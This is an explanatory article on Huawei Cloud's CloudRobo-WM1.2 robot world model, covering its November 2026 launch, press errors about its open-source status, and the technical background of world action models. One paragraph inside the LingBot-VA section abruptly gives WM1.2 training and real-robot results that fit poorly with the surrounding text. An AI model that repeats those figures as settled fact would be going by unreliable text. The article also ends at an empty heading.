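# Huawei Cloud's CloudRobo-WM1.2, a robot world model trained on Ascend chips

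## The announcement and the release

CloudRobo-WM1.2 is an AI model that predicts how the scene around a robot will change and generates the robot's movements for carrying out a task. Huawei Cloud, the cloud computing business of the Chinese technology group Huawei, developed the model and says it used Huawei's own Ascend AI processors to train it. Huawei Cloud calls it an "embodied world model". A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to a given action, and "embodied" means that the model serves machines with a physical body.

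Huawei Cloud presented the model at an online event in mid-November 2026, describing it as its first "Ascend-native" embodied world model and announcing that it had placed first on two robot benchmarks. On 30 November the company published the weights and code on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site. As of December 2026, the model is in public beta. Nearly all the technical information about it comes from Huawei Cloud, much of it through journalists' reports of what the company's staff said at the event.

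### From notice to download

Huawei Cloud announced on 12 November that it would stream the launch on 16 November from 14:00 to 15:30 Beijing time, according to Phoenix (凤凰网), in *华为首款昇腾原生世界模型发布会定档11月16日* (2026). Zhou Yuefeng, whom China Daily's *Huawei Cloud champions public cloud as key to AI* (2026) identifies as a Huawei director and the chief executive of Huawei Cloud, was to open the programme by speaking about an "Agentic Cloud" before the model was presented. The programme details come from *Huawei Cloud publie en open source CloudRobo-WM 1.2 sur GitCode* (2026), an AI-written summary on the French site Le Fil Robotique of a report by the technology outlet Pandaily.

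Wu Xiaodong, president of Huawei Cloud's embodied AI product line and director of its Embodied AI Lab, presented the model on 16 November. Liu Liu, the lab's chief model expert, then explained the architecture and showed robots at work in industrial and retail settings. Wu said Huawei Cloud would open-source the weights, inference software and code, and that more models would follow in the first quarter of 2027, East Money (东方财富网) reported that afternoon in *华为云发布具身世界模型 基于国产算力昇腾进行训练* (2026). The technology site Zhidongxi (智东西) gave 30 November as the date of the open-source release, which East Money had not included, in *刚刚，华为首个具身世界模型来了！国产算力训出，拿下双冠* (2026).

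Nobody outside the company and its partners could download the model on the day of the launch. According to Le Fil Robotique, Pandaily's report of the event described an announcement rather than a release, since Huawei Cloud had given no download link and had publicly listed neither weights nor a code repository. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud plans to open-source its Ascend-based world model for robots* (2026), published online during the event, also described the open-source release as a future step.

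Much of the other coverage wrongly reported that the model had already been open-sourced. The Paper (澎湃新闻) used "released and open-sourced" in its headline, *华为云“行业AI梦工厂”发布并开源昇腾原生具身世界模型* (2026), but wrote in the text only that Huawei Cloud "announced open-sourcing". The Chinese phrase has no tense, so it can mean that the company had open-sourced the model or that it planned to, and headline writers assumed it already had. Less than two hours later, the business site TMTPost (钛媒体) used the same "released and open-sourced" in the text of *华为云发布CloudRobo具身世界模型的同时也打出了三张底牌*. Phoenix repeated it the next day in *华为云发布昇腾原生具身世界模型CloudRobo-WM1.2* (2026), which also placed the launch in Hangzhou.

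By 19 November the error included a specific date. The financial site CFi (中财网), in *华为云开源具身模型 福龙马卡位物理AI底座* (2026), wrote that Huawei Cloud had open-sourced the model on 16 November, and it cited analysts' notes that treated the open-sourcing as a breakthrough for Chinese computing power. The model could not be downloaded for another eleven days. In English, ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Cloud Launches 'Industry AI Dream Factory' and Open-Sources Embodied World Model* (2026) called the model "newly open-sourced" on 20 November, relying on a report in the Chinese newspaper Securities Daily. For two weeks, reports of the two first places circulated together with the statement that the model was open, so readers could easily assume that outsiders could check those results.

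Huawei Cloud released the model on schedule. The 30 November version of its documentation describes a pretrained base model and code for running it and training it further, which the company distributes through two GitCode repositories. Le Fil Robotique, again working from Pandaily, reports that the documentation still labels the model a public beta and adds no new benchmark scores. The public record of the release is therefore thin, consisting of a machine-written summary of one outlet's reading of the company's documentation. The date and the beta label are simple enough to be relayed accurately this way, but finer technical details deserve more caution.

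### The platform behind the name

The "CloudRobo" in the model's name refers to Huawei Cloud's older platform for building robot software, on which developers prepare data, train models, test them in simulation and connect real robots to the cloud. Huawei Cloud launched the platform at its annual developer conference, which opened in Dongguan on 20 June 2025 (Huawei Cloud, 2025). Zhang Ping'an, then the chief executive, said there that the company would not build robots: "We leave the hardware to our partners" (TMTPOST, *Huawei Cloud Unveils CloudRobo Platform for Embodied AI*, 2025). Huawei Cloud kept to this strategy at the November event, where it again offered computing power, models and a development platform, and left the machines to other firms.

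Huawei Cloud presented WM1.2 under the banner of its "Industry AI Dream Factory", which launched a year after CloudRobo. Phoenix noted on 12 November that the Dream Factory had opened in June 2026 with four sections, for healthcare, embodied AI, manufacturing and scientific computing. ChinaTechNews therefore made a second error when it described the Dream Factory as a new initiative unveiled alongside the model.

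WM1.2 is not Huawei Cloud's first world model of any kind. At the 2025 conference, the company released the Pangu World Model, part of Huawei's general Pangu family of AI models. CRN Asia's *Huawei reshaping industries with AI cloud services and upgraded Pangu models* describes it as a generator of digital physical spaces for training self-driving systems and robots. Zhidongxi's headline announced WM1.2 as Huawei's first embodied world model. The notice of 12 November made a narrower claim, that WM1.2 was the Dream Factory's first *Ascend-native* world model. The significance of that claim depends on what "Ascend-native" means.

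### A robot arm and a cup

Wu used the example of a cup to explain the model. According to Zhidongxi, Wu said that a robot that sees a cup should know what it is and where it is, and should also predict how it will move if pushed and whether it will tip over. A similar example can introduce the field's vocabulary. Suppose a robot arm on a workbench has to move a cup from the edge of the bench onto a tray.

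At any moment, the robot's software receives an *observation*, which consists of the current camera images, the angles of the arm's joints, and how far the gripper is open. An observation never shows the whole scene. The arm may block the camera's view of the handle as it reaches forward, and if someone shifts the camera slightly, the same cup appears in a different place in the image. Wu said conventional robot vision breaks down when it has to deal with blocked views, shifted cameras, or motion.

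An *action* is a command to the motors for the next instant, such as turning the elbow two degrees or closing the gripper slightly. Moving one cup takes a long series of actions. The *policy* is the part of the software that turns observations and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", into actions. The robot acts, the cameras record the result, the policy computes what to do next, and the loop repeats. If the cup slips, a later observation shows the slip and the policy can correct for it.

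A world model instead predicts what will happen next, given the scene and a possible action. For example, it might predict that a push near the rim will tip a cup over, while a push near the base will slide it along. A prediction does not itself move the robot, and a policy can work well without explicitly predicting the future. Some systems use separate modules for prediction and control. *Genie Envisioner* (2025), for instance, describes a robot platform with one module that infers a policy from an instruction and another that simulates the results of the robot's actions, both built around the same world model. According to Huawei Cloud, WM1.2 predicts the scene and generates actions on the basis of one shared network.

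In robotics, an *embodiment* is a particular robot body, with its own joints, gripper, sensors and command format. The instruction "move the cup ten centimetres to the left" becomes a different list of numbers for an arm with six joints than for an arm with seven. A two-armed robot also has to decide which hand to use, and a robot on wheels could drive. Data from one embodiment is therefore of limited direct use to another, so developers advertise the range of bodies their models cover. The Chinese robot maker Unitree, for example, presents *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025) as spanning several types of embodiment.

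Everything a robot model has learned is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a saved set of weights, called a checkpoint, can in principle run the model, but a robot often needs more than that. Dexbotic's *DW05-Robotwin*, a comparable model that predicts both video and actions, comes as one large file of weights, and its users also need a small file of normalisation statistics. Training scales joint readings to a standard numerical range, and these statistics convert the network's output back into real movements. Without them, the arm would receive numbers on the wrong scale and could miss a cup it was reaching for. When a company promises to "open" a robot model, it matters which of these files it plans to release.

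Training usually happens in two stages. *Pretraining* is long and expensive, and the network learns from large amounts of mixed data. From videos of people in kitchens, for example, it may learn that cups fall when someone pushes them over an edge. *Post-training* then adapts the network to a particular robot, task or benchmark. Alibaba Cloud followed this pattern with another robot world model, *Qwen-RobotWorld* (2026). It first trained the model on general data and videos of people handling objects, then deepened the model's knowledge of robots in four further phases, keeping some general data in every batch so that the model would not lose what it had learned earlier.

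Pretraining a large model requires a cluster of processors and far more computing power than post-training, so most outside developers will start from finished weights and do only the post-training. On 16 November, Huawei Cloud promised code for post-training but only a set of "best practices" for pretraining.

Developers then need to find out how well the arm does its job, and testing on real hardware is slow. A *simulation benchmark* tests the policy in software instead. A physics simulator runs the policy repeatedly with a virtual arm, cup and tray, putting the cup in a different place each time. The usual score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the cup ends up on the tray. Such tests are cheap, and since everyone can run the same tasks, the scores of different models are comparable if their developers followed the same rules. But a real cup may be wet or half full, so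 its friction and weight can differ from the values a programmer gave the virtual one.

A world model is easy to confuse with a physics simulator because both calculate what happens to an object such as a cup. A world model learns regularities from data, whereas engineers write a simulator's rules by hand. East Money makes the two sound similar by saying that a world model lets robots train and be tested in simulation before the move to real hardware. Some world models are used this way, apparently including the Pangu World Model of 2025. In the benchmarks where Huawei Cloud reports first places, however, WM1.2 generates the actions within an environment provided by a simulator.

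### What Huawei Cloud claimed

The company made four main claims about the model, and each leaves a question open.

1. WM1.2 is a world model that also generates actions, and Huawei Cloud credits prediction with giving it a better representation of the scene; does the prediction make the robot act better, or does it merely accompany the actions?
2. The model is "Ascend-native", which TMTPost takes to mean that the whole chain from basic operations to model architecture runs on Huawei's processors; how much of that has Huawei Cloud documented, and does the model need those processors to run?
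3. It ranked first on the simulation benchmarks RoboTwin 2.0 and LIBERO-Pro 2.0, with the averages of 88.98 and 81.7 per cent that Phoenix attributes to official results; first among which models, and who did the measuring?
4. It is open source; do the files on GitCode and the company's own licence give outsiders what that term normally promises, when Huawei Cloud reserves the code of its training framework for core partners?

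## World models, action policies and models that combine them

Huawei Cloud's first claim is that WM1.2 is a world model that also generates actions. Such a model would combine two kinds that roboticists define separately. Let $o$ be the present observation, $o'$ the observations over the next second or so, $a$ the robot's actions in that time, and $\ell$ the instruction. The model produces the actions as an *action chunk*, a short sequence generated in one run that the robot carries out before the next run. Since the future is uncertain and most tasks allow more than one good movement, these models learn a probability distribution $p$ and sample their outputs from it. In the notation $p(\cdot \mid \cdot)$, the inputs are to the right of the vertical bar.

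A *world model* predicts future observations from present ones and an action:

$$p(o' \mid o, a)$$

*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, gives this definition and applies it broadly. The prediction may be an image or something more compact, such as the position and speed of each object. The action may be a motor command, a camera movement or a sentence. In every case the action comes from outside the model, so an engineer can have the model predict the results of movements that no sensible policy would choose, such as knocking the cup off the bench. This makes world models useful for testing policies. *PiL-World* (2026), for instance, describes a model that turns a policy's proposed actions into predicted camera images, which then serve as the policy's next input, so no robot has to move.

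A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy, and it maps the observation and the instruction straight to actions:

$$p(a \mid o, \ell)$$

Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings of people controlling robots. The usual baseline is π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* that correct actions alone provide too little training signal, because a single network has to learn from them how to recognise objects, how objects move and how to control motors.

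A *world action model* (WAM) covers future observations and actions together:

$$p(o', a \mid o, \ell)$$

The action is now to the left of the bar, so it is an output instead of an input. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) named this family "world action models" in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. They preferred "world" to "video" because later models might predict touch or force instead of images.

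### Predict the scene, then infer the action

The rules of probability allow anyone to split a joint distribution into two factors:

$$p(o', a \mid o, \ell) = p(o' \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid o, o', \ell)$$

The left-hand factor predicts the scene, and the right-hand factor, *inverse dynamics*, infers the action that leads from the present scene to the predicted one. Suppose a bottle stands between the cup and the tray, so the arm has to carry the cup past it on one side. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a future in which the cup passes on the left, and 0.9 to a certain leftward swing given that future, the probability of that future and that swing together is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

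This split is attractive because the scene prediction can be trained on plentiful video that has no record of motor commands. Only the inverse dynamics needs recordings from robots. Ye and colleagues simplify the inverse dynamics further by leaving out the instruction, assuming that the predicted scene already reflects it.

The same joint distribution also splits in the opposite order:

$$p(o', a \mid o, \ell) = p(a \mid o, \ell)\; p(o' \mid o, a, \ell)$$

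Here a policy of the VLA kind comes first, and a world model then predicts what its actions will do. On paper the two products are equal. In a trained network the order decides what developers can leave out. If the policy comes first, the robot can stop as soon as it has the actions. If the scene comes first, the actions depend on a future that the model has yet to generate. Getting rid of that dependence exactly would mean averaging over every possible future:

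$$p(a \mid o, \ell) = \int p(o' \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid o, o', \ell)\, do'$$

In practice the software draws one future, or a few, and acts on that.

### Flow matching

Most recent WAMs learn both video and actions by *flow matching*, a method for turning random noise into data. Li and colleagues set it out as follows. Take an example $x$ from the training data, which may be an action chunk or a compressed video frame, and random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size. Mix them in a proportion $s$ between 0 and 1:

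$$x_s = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,x$$

At $s=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $s=1$ it is the real example. As $s$ grows, the mixture travels in a straight line with the constant velocity $x-\epsilon$. The network $v$ receives the mixture, the value of $s$ and the context $c$ (here the observation and the instruction), and training pushes its output towards that velocity:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(x_s, s, c) - (x - \epsilon)\rVert^2$$

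Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over examples, noise and values of $s$. A WAM has one such loss for actions and one for video, and its developers choose the weight of each. To generate a new sample, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the network's velocities in steps from $s=0$ to $s=1$. Some papers reverse the scale, putting the noise at 1.

Suppose the action is a single number, the gripper's sideways shift in units of ten centimetres. A shift of +1 takes the cup past the bottle on the right, −1 takes it past on the left, and 0 drives it into the bottle. For the example $x=1$ and the noise $\epsilon=0.4$, the mixture at $s=0.5$ is 0.7 and the correct velocity is 0.6. A network that predicts a velocity of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.01.

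If half the demonstrations pass on the left and half on the right, the starting noise, say 0.4 again, gives no clue about the side. The velocity with the smallest expected error at that point is therefore the average over both cases, −0.4, and a single full step lands at 0, where the bottle is. Taking more steps lets the choice of side emerge during generation. With a perfectly trained network and normally distributed noise, two half-steps end at 0.38, and ten steps end at 1.00, a clean pass on the right.

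Each step runs the network again, and a video contains far more numbers than an action chunk. Much of the research on WAMs is about avoiding this computation.

A model can also use different noise levels for video and actions. It works as a world model when the action is clean and the future is noisy, and performs inverse dynamics when the noise levels are reversed. *HWAM* (2026) describes Unified World Models as a system of this type that can serve as a policy, a predictor, an inverse-dynamics model or a plain video generator.

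### Four designs

Zhang and colleagues sort video-based WAMs into four designs, which differ in what happens between the camera image and the motor command.

With *imagine then execute*, a video model generates a short clip of the cup moving to the tray. A separate inverse-dynamics network then compares the current image with the clip and outputs commands that should produce the motion it shows. Engineers can watch the clip and train the two networks on different data. But if the clip shows the cup passing through the bottle, the commands will be wrong too.

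*Video-feature conditioning* avoids most of the video generation. The software runs the video model without finishing a clip and passes the numbers computed inside the network to an action network. This works if those numbers already encode where the cup is heading. The drawback is that nobody can inspect the plan. Zhang and colleagues point out that the policy may be exploiting features that merely correlate with the task.

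*Joint video and action generation* uses a single model that starts from noise for both the video and the actions and refines them together. At every step, the partly denoised video can influence the partly denoised actions, and in many versions the actions also influence the video. Training on both together should keep them consistent, but it requires robot recordings that include the actions, and these are scarce. The weights that work well for video are also not always the ones that work well for control.

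The remaining design uses *video prediction only as a training signal*. The network learns to predict video alongside actions, and the developers remove the video part before deployment. The deployed network turns a camera image into commands, much as a VLA does. Any benefit must come from how the video loss shaped the weights during training.

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) contrasts joint models, in which errors in the predicted video also train the part that generates actions, with cascades, in which that part only receives the predicted frames.

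Researchers sometimes classify the same system differently. Zhang and colleagues place Li and colleagues' LingBot-VA under joint generation, while Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, group it with models that predict video first and then derive actions from it. Both classifications are reasonable, because LingBot-VA's video and action parts are trained together but run one after the other.

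### DreamZero, LingBot-VA and GigaWorld-Policy

Ye and colleagues at Nvidia built DreamZero, which generates video and actions jointly. They started from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator, and added little beyond small components that read the robot's joints and encode and decode its actions. The network refines video and actions at the same noise level. After each chunk, the software replaces the predicted frames in the network's memory with real camera images, so errors in the video do not accumulate.

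The team trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of remote-controlled work by AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, in 22 places. It then tested the model in new surroundings with new objects, and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On tasks that occurred in the training data, DreamZero's average score was 62.2 per cent, compared with 27.4 per cent for the best VLA. On tasks absent from the data, such as untying shoelaces, the scores were 39.5 and 16.3 per cent. The VLAs had trained on the same recordings as well as thousands of hours from other robots, so a lack of robot data does not explain their lower scores.

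However, all the models score higher with partial credit than when only completed tasks count. In a separate test with a Franka arm, DreamZero reached 49 per cent progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5 per cent), compared with 5 and 3 for the two VLAs. Ye and colleagues traced most of DreamZero's failures to errors in the generated video, which the arm then followed accurately.

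Speed was the other difficulty, since a straightforward version took 5.7 seconds to compute a chunk that lasted 1.6 seconds. Ye and colleagues cut this to 150 milliseconds on Nvidia's GB200 hardware. Part of the gain came from training the model further to produce clean actions from very noisy video, after which a single step was enough. They found that leaving out the video would have helped little, because the number of steps and the depth of the network account for most of the delay in a model of this size.

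LingBot-VA, from the company Robbyant, is smaller and keeps prediction and action further apart. Its video stream comes from Wan2.2, a generator with 5 billion parameters. The action stream has the same number of layers but a quarter of the width, and adds about 350 million parameters. The two streams exchange information at every layer. For each chunk, the video stream takes three steps and stops at $s=0.6$, which leaves the predicted scene blurred. The action stream then takes ten steps and produces finished commands from that scene and the record of what has happened so far. It can work from a blurred scene because Li and colleagues added noise to the video during training.

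Huawei Cloud trained its robot world model, CloudRobo-WM1.2, on Ascend chips, using roughly 16,000 hours of robot data for pretraining. With 50 demonstrations of each new task, the model outperformed π0.5 on all six tasks tested on a real robot, including making breakfast, inserting tubes and folding trousers.

LingBot-VA also contains a world model in the strict sense, because one of its steps computes $p(o' \mid o, a)$. While the arm carries out one chunk of actions, the software computes the next, so the camera image it uses is out of date by the time the new chunk starts. Li and colleagues first let the model continue from its own earlier prediction, but the predicted video drifted away from reality. They then added a step in which the network takes the last real image and the actions under way, predicts the resulting scene, and plans from there. LingBot-VA 2.0 keeps this step. Zhang,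 Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, trained it from scratch to predict forward in time, instead of converting a finished video generator, and report control at up to 225 actions per second.

*GigaWorld-Policy* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at GigaAI, uses the opposite order, generating actions from the present observation and then predicting the video that those actions should produce. An *attention mask*, which sets which parts of the input may influence which others, lets the actions influence the future frames but not the reverse, so deleting the future frames leaves the actions unchanged. In training, the model predicts 48 actions and four future frames, and the action loss counts five times as much as the video loss. On the robot, it normally produces only actions.

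On an Nvidia A100 processor, GigaWorld-Policy took 360 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 225 for π0.5 and 3,231 for Motus, a WAM that generates video and actions jointly. Across four real tasks, such as clearing a desk and stacking bowls, GigaWorld-Policy's average success rate was 83 per cent, against 76 for Motus and 69 for π0.5. Each model had 20 trials per task, so the lead over Motus is about six trials out of 80 and may be due to chance.

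The team's comparison of training methods is more informative. Without any future frames in training, the success rate was 60 per cent according to the results table, or 65 according to the text. With one predicted frame it was 76 per cent and with four it was 83, but with twelve it was 76 again. Pretraining on robot and first-person human video mattered about as much, as the model reached only 57 per cent without it.

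*GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept the scheme and gave the actions their own network, which reduced the delay to about 85 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The model is also trained to predict the consequences of given actions, as a world model does, although the robot never uses these predictions.

### Does the robot need the prediction?

A WAM that runs without its video part computes $p(a \mid o, \ell)$, the same distribution as a VLA. If it works just as well that way, video prediction is useful only during training. Yuan and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the robot maker Galaxea AI, tested whether this is the case.

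Fast-WAM is one of several versions of a single architecture with 6 billion parameters. It is trained to predict video but skips the prediction at run time. Instead, the video network processes the current image once, and the action network works from the result. Two other versions predict video at run time, one generating video and actions jointly and the other generating the video first. Another version works like Fast-WAM but was not trained to predict video.

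On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.8 per cent of attempts, the two predicting versions in 90.6 and 91.3 per cent, and the version without video training in 83.8 per cent. When a real robot had to fold towels, the version without video training succeeded in only 10 per cent of attempts, far behind the other three. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 810 for the version that generates video first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the main value of video prediction may lie in training.

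This fits the GigaWorld-Policy results, but both teams mostly tested their models in conditions close to the training data. The Fast-WAM study also included only one real-world task, towel folding, and the pretrained π0.5 did best on it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls the real-world evidence for Fast-WAM limited.

Other groups got different results when they changed the test conditions. *Faster-WAM* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same designs using a common video backbone and training recipe. The models were trained on LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, and tested on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects. Fast-WAM fell from 97.6 per cent on the original tasks to 49.1 per cent on the altered ones. A version that generates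 video and actions jointly scored 66.3 per cent on the altered tasks.

Their own model, Faster-WAM, reached 73.6 per cent without fully generating any future frames. It fills the places for those frames with noise, runs the video network over them once, and stores the network's internal numbers. The action network uses these numbers at each of its ten steps. Even to compute a first, rough velocity, the video network has to estimate how the scene might develop, and the stored numbers retain some of that information. Faster-WAM took 253 milliseconds on an Nvidia L20 processor, compared with 321 for Fast-WAM. It was faster because its action network uses the stored numbers at only some of its layers.

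To check that future frames caused the improvement, Zhao and colleagues trained a copy of Faster-WAM without the places for them. It scored 51.0 per cent, barely more than Fast-WAM. With a changed camera position, the copy succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts and the full model in 54 per cent. This is the clearest evidence that future frames matter at run time, because the two models otherwise share the same design and training.

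A policy can also be robust without predicting the future. In the same comparison, OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that makes no such predictions, scored 69.6 per cent, ahead of the joint version. Unlike the WAMs, though, it had the advantage of pretraining on robot data.

(A different paper with the same name, *Faster-WAM* (2026), keeps Fast-WAM's scheme without the future and speeds it up almost fourfold by shrinking the action network.)

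In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) found by far the largest differences. They trained a Fast-WAM-style policy, which acts without generating the future, and a policy that generates the future first. Both were trained on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot recordings, and tested on unfamiliar tasks. The Fast-WAM-style policy often handled the wrong object, or gave up on the right one after a missed grasp. When it had to put three blocks into a bowl, it placed at least one in 80 per cent of trials but never all three, whereas the other policy placed all three in 85 per cent. The underlying video model could still predict plausible futures in these scenes, so the network contained the relevant knowledge, but the policy working only from the present image made poor use of it.

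The success rates, in per cent, compare as follows.

| Test | No future at run time | Future at run time |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, familiar conditions (Yuan and colleagues) | 91.8 | 90.6 joint; 91.3 video first |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered conditions (Zhao and colleagues) | 49.1 | 66.3 joint; 73.6 Faster-WAM |
| Real robot picking strawberries, altered conditions (Zhao and colleagues) | 45.6 | 55.6 joint; 71.1 Faster-WAM |
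| LIBERO-PRO, altered conditions (Kapoor and colleagues) | 44.5 | 51.6 video first |
| Simulated tasks after DROID training, unfamiliar (Kapoor and colleagues) | 9.2 | 96.7 video first |
| Real robot after DROID training, unfamiliar (Kapoor and colleagues) | 13.3 | 80.0 video first |

Skipping the prediction barely lowers performance in familiar conditions but sometimes lowers it a lot in new ones. The size of that loss is uncertain, with gaps ranging from 7 to almost 90 percentage points. On LIBERO-PRO, the gap shrinks to about 3 points if the video model and the policy are trained one after the other instead of together. Both groups that found large losses were also promoting an alternative to Fast-WAM, but their results agree on the direction of the effect, and the GigaWorld-Policy experiments do not contradict them. GigaAI tested a version without the attention mask, in which actions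 could draw on future frames. It scored 81 per cent, against 83 with the mask, but the test did not cover unfamiliar conditions.

The robot doesn't seem to need a finished video either. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the policy only needs enough information to tell one possible future from another. In the bottle example, that information must show that the cup will pass on the right, but it need not show what the tray looks like afterwards. A single run of an ordinary flow-matching network may not show which side the cup will take, because its first velocity averages over both sides. They therefore trained their model, iWAM, to link each noise sample to one particular future, so that a single run gives the policy information about one definite future. In simulation, iWAM came close to the success rate of the policy that generates a full future, with about a sixth of the delay.

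### Which sense fits WM1.2

Zhang and colleagues' tutorial is inconsistent about whether a model that skips prediction at run time is still a WAM. It defines a WAM as a policy that couples actions with predicted observations "during inference", but also includes models that predict only in training. It is simpler to define a WAM by its training and to describe separately what it computes in a particular run. Fast-WAM is then a WAM that runs as a direct policy. When run this way, it is not acting as a world model in the strict sense, because it does not take an action as input and return a predicted scene.

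CloudRobo-WM1.2 fits the definition of a WAM if its shared network works as Huawei Cloud describes. The company calls it an "embodied world model", which is defensible in the loose sense used by much of the industry. In the strict sense, the label would apply only if the model can also predict the results of actions that a user supplies. Some systems combine the two roles. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes τ0-WM, which pairs joint video and action prediction with a simulator that takes actions as input.

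Huawei Cloud's benchmark success rate measures the robot's actions, so even if WM1.2 did rank first, that would not show that it predicts scenes accurately. Whether prediction helped the robot during the test depends on which of the model's four inference modes was used.

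## How CloudRobo-WM1.2 predicts and acts

CloudRobo-WM1.2 can generate actions in two ways, each with or without a prediction of the scene, which makes four inference modes. All four use the same backbone, the large network that processes the sensor data. Huawei Cloud explained this design in talks at the launch, and journalists' accounts of the talks outline it but give few sizes and no formulas. Similar models with published designs show how such parts usually work.

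### Four kinds of input

Suppose the model begins a new run as the arm reaches for the cup, just after its forearm has blocked the camera's view. Huawei Cloud calls its scheme for representing the scene *Perceive-Predict-Act* (PPA). According to Zhidongxi, the scheme combines colour video, semantic features, depth and point clouds. Networks of this type first convert their input into *tokens*, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of the input, such as one patch of an image. The backbone then processes the tokens together.

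Colour video shows appearance and recent history. The newest frame shows only the forearm, but a frame from half a second ago still shows the cup. If the cup was sliding then, comparing two frames also gives its direction and speed.

Semantic features are numbers that an image network computes to encode what each part of a picture shows. Pictures of the same cup in shadow and in bright light differ in almost every pixel, but the cup's semantic features should be similar in both. If the tip of the handle sticks out from behind the forearm, the features of that small patch may be enough to identify the cup.

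Depth is the distance from the camera to the nearest surface at each pixel. If the cup was 80 centimetres from the camera and the pixels where it appeared now show a depth of 50 centimetres, something has moved in front of it. If they show 120 centimetres, the distance to the wall behind the bench, the cup is no longer there. A colour image alone may not be enough to distinguish these cases.

A *point cloud* is a set of points in three-dimensional space, which software usually computes from depth. Let $u$ be a pixel's horizontal distance from the centre of the image, $Z$ its depth and $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels. The point then lies a distance $X$ to the side of the camera's axis:

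$$X = \frac{uZ}{f}$$

The vertical position follows in the same way. A rotation $R$ and a shift $t$ convert the point from the camera's coordinates to the robot's:

$$p_{\text{robot}} = R\,p_{\text{camera}} + t$$

This conversion matters when the camera moves. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, the cup is 80 centimetres away, and someone pushes the camera 5 centimetres sideways. The cup shifts by 600 × 5 / 80 = 37.5 pixels in the image, and a policy that links pixel positions directly to arm movements could miss it by 5 centimetres. The cup's position in the robot's coordinates stays the same, provided the software updates $t$ to account for the camera's movement. Otherwise, every point is off by the same 5 centimetres.

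Point clouds also make it easy to merge views from several cameras, so a wrist camera could capture the side of the cup that the forearm hides from the other camera. However, they depend on good depth readings, and depth cameras often fail on glass and polished metal.

A change of viewpoint can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *国产算力加速进入具身智能* (2026), Wang Jing of National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) cites research in which a model's accuracy fell from 62.72 to 7.62 per cent when the viewpoint changed. TMTPost gives the same figures and adds that training on a full range of viewpoints brought accuracy to only 34.35 per cent. Neither outlet names the study, and the figures are not for WM1.2. The launch coverage does not include a test of WM1.2 with a blocked or shifted camera.

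Not every comparable model takes in geometry. Dexmal's *DW05* (2026) lists its inputs as language, images or video, and the robot's type, state and actions, with no depth or point clouds. Huawei Cloud also trains WM1.2 on recordings without depth, so a robot running it may not need a depth camera either, though this is unclear from the coverage.

### Learning to predict the inputs

The "Predict" in PPA refers to an additional task during training. A recording contains the next second as well as the present one, so the training software can compare the network's prediction with what the sensors went on to measure. Zhidongxi describes this as supervision from predicting several kinds of future data. An objective of this type has the general form

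$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \sum_m \lambda_m L_m$$

where $m$ runs over the kinds of data (colour, semantics, depth and points), $L_m$ is the prediction error for each, and $\lambda_m$ sets how much that error counts. The coverage gives neither Huawei Cloud's actual formula nor its weights, and does not say how far ahead the model predicts.

The extra task might help because doing it well requires the network to keep track of things the camera cannot currently see. In the example of the hidden cup, the forearm has moved on a second later in the recording and the cup is visible again. A network that has lost the cup's position will predict an empty bench, and training on that error adjusts its weights towards retaining the position.

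Predicting depth and points penalises errors in distance. A predicted image can look right even though the cup in it is three centimetres too far away, which is enough for the gripper to miss it. Semantic features omit much of the detail that makes video take so much compute to predict, such as reflections on the cup's glaze, but still record which object is where.

Wang says in plain terms that the robot predicts how an action will change its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. A model that did this would take the action as an input, which would make it a world model in the strict sense. In the four modes that Zhidongxi lists, however, the action is always an output. The backbone may also be able to accept a proposed action and predict its result, as LingBot-VA's network can, but the launch coverage describes no mode that does this.

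### Two paths to an action

Huawei Cloud's *DualAct* ("Dual-path Unified Expert Training") gives the model two ways to produce an action chunk after the backbone has processed the scene. In *World Action*, which Huawei Cloud recommends for precision, the backbone generates the actions itself. *Expert Action* is intended for speed and uses the action expert, a smaller network attached to the backbone, to generate them.

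Both paths are trained on the same action target, according to TMTPost. If the operator in a recording carried the cup past the bottle on the right, the training software compares both outputs with that movement. But the paths have different weights and may make different errors. If the demonstrations went both ways around the bottle, one path may output a left-hand route and the other a right-hand route in the same situation.

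If WM1.2 works like similar models, its action expert draws on the backbone's tokens at every layer and cannot produce a sensible action until the backbone has processed the camera images. TMTPost's comparison of the expert to a knee-jerk reflex, which bypasses the brain, would then be misleading. The fast path saves computation by reducing the backbone's work, but it still uses the backbone.

*HarmoWAM* (2026) describes another design with two paths. Its developers train a world model, freeze it, and then train a predictive action expert, a reactive one, and a gating network that chooses between them, each with its own loss function. In WM1.2, the customer instead picks the mode to suit the available computing power and the acceptable delay. None of the accounts of WM1.2 mentions automatic switching, for example to the precise path for the last two centimetres of a grasp.

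### Separate weights, shared attention

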